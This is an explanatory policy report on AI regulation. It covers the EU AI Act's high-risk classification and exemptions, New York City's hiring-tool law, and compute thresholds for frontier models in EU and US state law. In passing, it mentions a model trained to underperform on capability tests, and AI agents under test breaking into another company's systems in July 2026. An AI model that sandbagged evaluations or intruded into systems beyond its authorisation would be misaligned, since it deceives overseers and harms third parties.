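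Data protection law has a longer but mixed record. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These decisions show that scraping faces was already unlawful in Europe without the AI Act. But Clearview disputed that the GDPR applied to it and kept its database despite the fines.

Companies that violate Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but enforcement has been slow to start. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote in early 2026 that authorities had been able to enforce the bans since August 2025 but had announced no action. The Commission's review gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The dates probably differ because the Act's rules on penalties took effect a year before its rules on market surveillance. In May 2026 member states were still designating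 their authorities, and Ireland planned to divide the bans among several regulators, including its central bank and its data protection commission.

Regulators used other laws against Grok. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Ireland's data protection commission began an inquiry in February. Under the amending regulation, the Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. The AI Office cannot apply the new ban to the images from January, because the ban began eleven months later.

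## High-risk systems and who decides what counts

Many AI systems that fall outside the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act are classed as high-risk, including software that searches recordings for a face after the event. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the Act will add as much as 17% to the development costs of the systems it affects. Providers therefore have a financial reason to prefer a category with fewer requirements, and under Article 6 they are the first to decide which category applies.

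### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) concerns products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under it if the system is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

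The European Union narrowed this route in July 2026, in the same regulation that banned non-consensual intimate images. A safety component is now a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops the lift doors from closing on a passenger would fall inside it. The failure test is important because providers choose their software's intended purpose, and the test applies whatever purpose they choose.

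The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area count. In employment, they include recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the list exhaustive, so an unlisted use, even a harmful one, is not high-risk under this route until the Commission adds it.

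Whether a system falls under Annex III usually depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider considerable control over the classification, much like the manufacturer that relabelled its household robot "for hotels". The draft guidelines limit that control. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. A line in the terms of service that forbids using the chatbot for recruitment is not enough if the company's website shows a personnel manager using it to choose between applicants.

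If the company consistently excludes recruitment but an employer sets up the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties. Article 25 transfers those duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk either, because the reviewer does not alter what the system is for. Yew and colleagues had suggested that a provider might put a human between a model's recommendation and the final decision, then argue that the software is not autonomous enough to be an "AI system". A provider might try the same argument about high-risk status.

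### The Article 6(3) filter

A system whose purpose is on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter", exempts a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents or sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report. A tool that proposes a substantially different result does not qualify.
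- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It may not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task before somebody assesses a case, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. It may not recommend an outcome.

The Commission thinks a system that meets one of these conditions needs no separate assessment of its risk and can be exempt even if some risk remains. But it also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, in light of the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This partly brings back the open-ended assessment of risk that the four conditions seem designed to avoid.

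A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Simply sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement or prediction.

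The person profiled does not have to be the person the decision affects. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. This use could qualify for the exemption, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk.

### One CV tool in two designs

Suppose a company sells software to employers that receive hundreds of applications for each job. One version compares each CV with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list, with labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Another version copies each applicant's education, past jobs and skills into a standard layout and stores the results in a database that recruiters can search.

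| Question | Tool that ranks candidates | Tool that reformats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Does Annex III list its purpose? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Yes, it processes applications for recruitment |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, it judges their suitability | No, it rearranges their data without judging them |
| Does it meet a condition of the filter? | No | Yes, as a procedural or preparatory task |
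| Result | High-risk | Exempt, if the provider documents and registers it |

Under the draft guidelines, the tool's evaluation only has to appreciably influence the decision, so it makes no difference that the recruiter can ignore the ranking.

(The Commission seems unsure which condition covers the reformatting tool. The draft describes the work as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks. Since a provider has to name the condition it relies on, the final version should correct this.)

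Small features can determine whether a tool is high-risk. The reformatting tool may convert foreign degrees into standard categories, provided it gives them no evaluative weight. It may also check a lawyer's bar membership against an official register and report "confirmed" or "not confirmed". But if it labels information as "useful" or "less useful", it probably goes beyond a procedural task. A background check that turns employment gaps and online activity into a risk score counts as profiling, so it is high-risk.

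The line is harder to draw for search tools. The draft exempts a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database, but it classifies as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, and produces a shortlist of matching profiles. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the database could get almost the same names. The Commission may have in mind a database that returns only literal matches and doesn't assess which profiles fit best. But many search engines also sort their results by relevance, and a recruiter with 400 applications may not read the ones ranked lowest.

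The software company might try to sell the ranking design as two products, one that extracts data from CVs and another that scores the data. But under the draft, components that together serve a listed purpose count as a single system, and the exemption for one of them does not apply if the combination influences key aspects of the decision.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, many organisations had hoped to use the filter to avoid high-risk status, but it offers them limited relief under the draft. The profiling rule is probably much of the reason, since software can hardly help an employer choose between people without evaluating them.

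### The delay and the shorter register

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The guidelines were due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The public consultation ran until 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final version will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

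Providers also have more time to prepare. The July 2026 regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One reason was a shortage of technical standards, which would tell providers in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

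The Act's high-risk duties will apply to systems that reach the market before the delayed dates only if their design later changes significantly. Under the amending regulation's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without those duties, while a competitor that launches a similar tool a month later would have to comply at once.

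This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make a system fairer. The advantage may not last long for software that needs frequent redesign, but the preamble does not define how large a change must be to count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are changed.

The July regulation also eased the duties of providers that use the filter. They must still write down their assessment before they put the system on the market, and they must still register the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. Parliament and the member states kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they dropped the requirements to summarise why the system qualifies for the exemption and to list the countries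 where the provider offers it.

The entry will still give the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on. For the reformatting tool, an outsider could see that the provider claims a "narrow procedural task", but not the reasoning behind the claim. A national authority can request the full assessment, but it first needs a reason to pick that system from the database. Without the list of countries, the authority may not know from the entry whether anyone sells the system in its territory.

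### The argument over self-assessment

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter criticises the filter for letting providers assess themselves. She argues more broadly that lobbying by technology companies and member states left the Act with weak oversight, wide exceptions and too much reliance on self-regulation. A provider can avoid the costs of a high-risk classification by claiming an exemption, unless an authority objects.

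There is also a good case for the filter. Without it, software that schedules job interviews or acknowledges applications could be subject to the same requirements as software that rejects applicants. Annex III would then cover far too much, and both small companies and the authorities that are supposed to look for serious problems would spend time on the resulting paperwork. A provider normally knows its system better than anyone, and requiring official approval for every exemption would delay harmless products.

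Self-assessment is common elsewhere in the Act. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside body to check that they meet the high-risk rules. A provider that classifies its CV-ranking tool as high-risk then assesses its own compliance.

Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority can re-examine a provider's classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent those rules. Proving that purpose may be difficult when the conditions are debatable. A provider could argue, for instance, that it sincerely regarded sorting search results by relevance as a preparatory task.

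appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, made an early attempt to measure how often the classification is debatable. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it examined 106 AI systems for business functions such as human resources, accounting and customer service. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the remaining 40% unclear. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission's own impact assessment had assumed 5% to 15%.

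These figures are a rough guide at best. The 106 systems were not a random sample of the market, and appliedAI worked from drafts of the Act, before the filter's wording was final. The Commission's examples should also have settled some unclear cases, especially in recruitment. But the size of the unclear group still supports part of Wachter's criticism. If every provider resolved its doubts in its own favour, all the unclear systems would count as low-risk, and many providers could defend that choice in good faith.

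Article 6 does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so it is too early to see how providers will use the filter. New York City has already tried a similar approach with employers.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce on 5 July 2023, regulates "automated employment decision tools". An employer may use such a tool to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

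The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 indicates possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require employers to stop using a tool with a ratio that low, but publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant who wants to sue.

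The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The law therefore should not cover the CV tool that only reformats applications. The ranking tool does produce a simplified output, so whether the law covers it depends on how the employer uses the ranking.

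In ordinary English, a ranking could substantially assist a recruiter even if she also considered other things. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a much narrower meaning in its April 2023 rules. An employer must do at least one of the following:

- rely solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- give the output more weight than any other single criterion; or
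- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgement.

Any one of the conditions is enough, but each is demanding. If an employer combines an interview with a ranking tool's score, the law applies when the score has a weight of 51% but not when the two are weighted equally. An employer could even use two scoring tools with equal weight and no human judgement, and on a literal reading neither tool would outweigh the other. A regulator might reasonably treat the pair as one tool, but the wording does not clearly require that.

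The EU draft would treat the same ranking tool quite differently.

| How an employer uses the ranking | Local Law 144 | AI Act, under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| It automatically rejects everyone outside the top 20 | Covered | High-risk |
| The ranking counts for 40%, an interview for 30% and a test for 30% | Covered | High-risk |
| The ranking and an interview count for 50% each | Not covered | High-risk |
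| A recruiter reads every CV and uses the ranking as a minor factor | Not covered | High-risk |

The rules also define a candidate as somebody who has applied for a specific position. A tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply is therefore outside the New York law, even if it effectively decides who hears about the job. (The department did not narrow everything. Its final definition of machine learning and related techniques was broader than the one in its previous draft.)

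### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the published audits and notices that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

These numbers are consistent with widespread lawbreaking but do not establish it. An employer without a published audit might not use any automated tool, might use one but give it too little weight to fall under the law, or might use a covered tool and ignore its legal obligations. A visitor to the employer's website could not tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

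The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, since the duty applies only to those that did. The rate is below 5% if all of them used such tools and 100% if only the 18 with published audits did. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, but finding it would take information about how each employer weighs its criteria, which the law does not require employers to publish.

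The employers' discretion also makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that measure, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them. An employer could even commission an audit, see a poor result and then give the tool less weight in its decisions, and it would no longer have to publish anything.

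For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. They concluded that the law had not defined covered tools or independent auditors clearly enough, so employers, software vendors and auditors had to work out the meaning among themselves, and did so in ways that failed to protect applicants.

A regulator can demand internal records, so it should be able to learn more than a student can online. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller, found that the city's department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody tells them an employer is using it. Those who did try to complain might not have reached the department, since the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test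 calls.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential cases. The gap suggests that the department's review was superficial, although some of the companies may have had a valid reason to consider themselves exempt.

The penalties give employers little reason to be cautious. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each. Each day of using an unaudited tool can count as a separate violation, so the total could become large, but only if the department discovers the tool and shows that the employer gave it enough weight for the law to apply.

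The New York evidence is about employers, while the AI Act requires the provider to classify its system, usually based on the purpose stated in its advertising and instructions. An outsider can check that purpose more easily than the weight an employer privately gives to a score. The EU database should also help, because a provider that uses the filter has to declare its exemption publicly.

However, the duty to register an exempt system applies only if the system falls within Annex III. A provider that decides its product is not intended for a listed use does not have to register it or document an assessment under Article 6. If a company sells a ranking tool as a general office assistant and concludes that recruitment is not an intended use, the database will contain no entry for the tool, whether or not the company is right.

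## Training-compute thresholds for frontier models

Intended purpose is a poor test for the models behind chatbots, because the same model can draft a letter, rank job applicants or search a computer network for weaknesses. Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models have mostly relied instead on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

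Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable one at present. The Commission considered it not feasible to list every ability that would make a model general-purpose.

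### Estimating the number

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

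DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk". Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold, but that would wrongly count computation for parameters the model doesn't use on a given token. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

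A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips achieved 50% of that speed, as the Commission assumes in its own examples, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The two methods agree if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. Both estimates are below the EU's threshold.

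Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### The EU's two thresholds

The lower EU threshold helps identify general-purpose models, whose providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's indicator is that a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate either language or images or video from text. Its consultation draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several small models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which the Act was not meant to cover.

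The Commission's 10²³ FLOP indicator for general-purpose models allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10²³ can be. Because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size, a smaller model can exceed the threshold when a larger one does not. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens does not.

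The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

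The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It must supply evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards do not count as such evidence, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than showing that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

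What counts as "most advanced" changes as the leading models improve, so a model slightly above 10²⁵ should become easier to exempt over time. A model below the threshold, such as V3, avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore works as a bright-line rule at first, but a standard can override it in either direction.

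The guidelines have a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company normally becomes the provider of the new version only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for V3 would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) will stay below this level.

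### The American state laws

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the higher of the EU's two thresholds. Any "frontier developer" must publish a basic report about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

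Most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to companies that meet both the compute threshold and the revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. The revenue test exempts small companies from these requirements, but revenue does not include investment. A start-up that had raised $5 billion but not yet sold anything could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and have only the lighter duties.

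An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and covered some models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators narrowed both provisions to address opponents' concerns.

New York's RAISE Act began with a different definition. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models distilled from them (trained on their outputs) at a cost above $5 million.

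The cost condition would have mattered more over time. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $112 million on H100-class chips running at half their peak speed. If the hourly price fell by a fifth, a model could exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside the definition.

An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced most of this with California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million tests as California's law and no clause on distillation. Illinois adopted both tests in July 2026 and will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

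| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text; exceptions both ways |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ | Provider can contest; Commission can designate models below |
| California, New York (amended) and Illinois | Above 10²⁶ | Heavier duties only with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, as first signed | Above 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million; some distilled models also covered |

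### The export control on model weights

The federal government briefly planned to use the same threshold for export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule before enforcing it. Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is under US export controls.

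Under this exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send a model's weights privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to put the same weights online for everyone, including that laboratory. The practical reason was that a licence requirement achieves little once anybody can download the file. But the exemption depended on whether the developer had published the weights, not on how dangerous they were. Few companies would give away their most valuable model just to avoid applying for a licence, so the exemption was more useful to developers that already intended to publish.

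### What the count leaves out

Recorded compute can be a poor measure of a distilled model's ability. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 200 billion active parameters. It then uses that model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them.

| Step | FLOP | Counted for the small model in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
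| Writing the text | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Training the small model | 6 × 10²³ | Yes |

The small model's total is 4.6 × 10²⁴, less than half the systemic-risk threshold. If the company published the text, the total would fall to 6 × 10²³. A lower count is partly justified because the small model would probably be weaker than the large one. But the count does not measure how much of the large model's ability the small model has kept.

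The guidelines are not entirely clear on whether a distilled model counts as the large model it was trained from. They treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, and they mention distillation as a technique that makes models hard to tell apart. The Commission could perhaps argue that a company's own distilled version is still the large model, but that argument would not work against a competitor who trained on the large model's public answers. According to JD Supra, California's law does not explicitly cover distilled models either.

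Companies can also divide the training between them. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below 10²⁶ by calling the last stage a new project. But a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A small firm therefore does not become a frontier developer by lightly adapting a huge open model.

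Read literally, California's definition of a frontier developer also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a second company buys it and adds another 6 × 10²⁵, the model counts as a frontier model, but neither company counts as a frontier developer because neither used enough compute on its own. A court might attribute the first company's compute to the second. New York's law handles companies that coordinate better, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". California's law combines the revenue of affiliated companies but does not explicitly combine their compute.

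The EU counts compute that a model inherits through existing weights, but its one-third test for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider has a similar weakness. If three companies modify a model one after another, each using 30% of the compute used so far, the total more than doubles, but none of them meets the test. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still intervene. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, instead used a fixed number. It covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

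Both the EU and the states count reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, toward their thresholds. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth as much training of the older kind. In Epoch's illustration, $2 million of the new training and $20 million of the older kind match a model that would otherwise have cost about $200 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. If it is roughly right, a model that reaches a fixed threshold is now more capable than one that reached it when legislators chose it, and many models they probably had in mind fall below it.

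No compute threshold includes the operations a model performs after its release. A user can often get better answers from a reasoning model by letting it run longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best result. An early version of New York's bill would have required developers to test how a model performed "with increased computational resources", but only for models the bill already covered.

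The EU also excludes experiments from a model's training-compute total if they improve the model only through what people learn from them. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A company can therefore use a lot of computing power to find a more efficient training method and report only the final run.

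### Why GPT-5 took less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every previous numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. These figures are outside estimates by Epoch AI and cover only the final training run, so the whole GPT-5 project may still have used more compute than GPT-4.5 did.

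Epoch also found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of these models probably used less than 6 × 10²⁵. They would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. If GPT-5 was also below 10²⁶, California's threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, its successor and the better model.

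Engineering constraints explain this much better than an attempt to avoid the thresholds does. Epoch argues that reinforcement learning offered better returns than a larger model, and that OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply it at GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI also faced competition. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. Avoidance is also unlikely because SB 53 became law in September 2025, after GPT-5's release. DeepSeek had a different reason to use less compute, since it could not easily buy better chips.

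There is little evidence that anyone has deliberately stayed below a compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* mentions critics who fear a "regulatory cliff", a sudden increase in duties that gives companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. That is a plausible prediction but not a documented case. At 10²⁶ operations, the incentive looks weak. Training costs over $100 million, while SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports, and its maximum penalty is $1 million. Few companies would accept a worse flagship model to save the cost of complying. A smaller European developer approaching 10²⁵ operations might have more reason to stop early.

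Less is known about the training compute of 2026 models. Epoch had expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. But SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state a model's training compute, and in the EU providers report the figure to the Commission, not to the public.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the rough price used above, slightly more than 1% of that would pay for 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. The total also includes research and serving customers, but it would be surprising if Anthropic's largest 2026 models were below the threshold. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

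### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they can prepare tests and security before a dangerous model exists. Compute is also difficult to hide completely, because a run of this size needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and a cloud company usually bills for it. According to the California Legislature, supporters of SB 53 stressed that it would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A university laboratory can therefore tell immediately that the law does not apply to it.

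These advantages support using compute to decide which models deserve attention, but not treating it as proof that a model is dangerous or safe. The EU's presumption is closer to this use than the state laws are, because the Commission can add a capable model that falls below the threshold. California's officials cannot add a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is.

Capability tests measure something closer to the actual concern than training compute does, and they would catch an efficient or distilled model. However, they can't be conclusive until there is a model to test, and the results depend on how hard testers try to bring out its abilities. A developer could also train the model to underperform. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may initially be inconsistent. A company that needs to know its obligations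 before an expensive training run would find it difficult to plan around such a test.

Rules could also regulate the company instead of the individual model. New York's original law partly did this by defining a large developer by its total spending on training frontier models, which had to exceed $100 million. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A test based on a company's total spending on AI research would be harder to avoid by distilling or dividing up models, and it could count experiments. But it might miss a newcomer that found a cheap method, and it could burden a large company whose models are unremarkable. Covering developers that meet either a spending test or a capability test would include both rich and efficient developers, but it would also cover more harmless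 models.

According to Crowell & Moring, a 2026 federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute threshold, leaving the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered. This is flexible, but developers cannot calculate in advance whether their models will be covered.

California chose a fixed compute threshold with a regular review. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to the risk that ordinary progress will push ever more models over the 10²⁶ threshold. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders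 can verify that it does. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still list which companies to cover among the choices California has to make. The department can only make recommendations, and any change needs a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

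## Catastrophic harm and the Hugging Face breach

California's compute and revenue tests determine which developers SB 53 covers. The law's definitions concerning harm determine what those developers must assess and report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a California official later told legislators that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

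### How much harm counts

Lawmakers and AI companies use similar terms for very different amounts of harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered "critical harm", as did New York's RAISE Act before it was amended. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework aims to prevent "severe harm", a term Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, referred to "catastrophic risks". The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" in general language, and a voluntary Code of Practice, written to help providers comply with the Act, names particular risks.

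| Document | Term | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime, or other harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident, with a listed cause |
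| RAISE Act, as first signed | Critical harm | 100 or more | $1 billion | Mass-casualty weapons or autonomous crime |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
| OpenAI (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| Anthropic (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | A model must cause the harm directly |
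| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | No number | No number | None in the definition |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number | Significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No number | No number | Names weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but others can count |

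If a model caused an accident that killed 200 people and destroyed $3 billion worth of property, the harm would be far above the thresholds in SB 53 and both versions of the New York law, but well below OpenAI's. A company may set its threshold as high as it likes for its own purposes, but SB 53 still requires its published framework to explain how it assesses and reduces risks at California's threshold.

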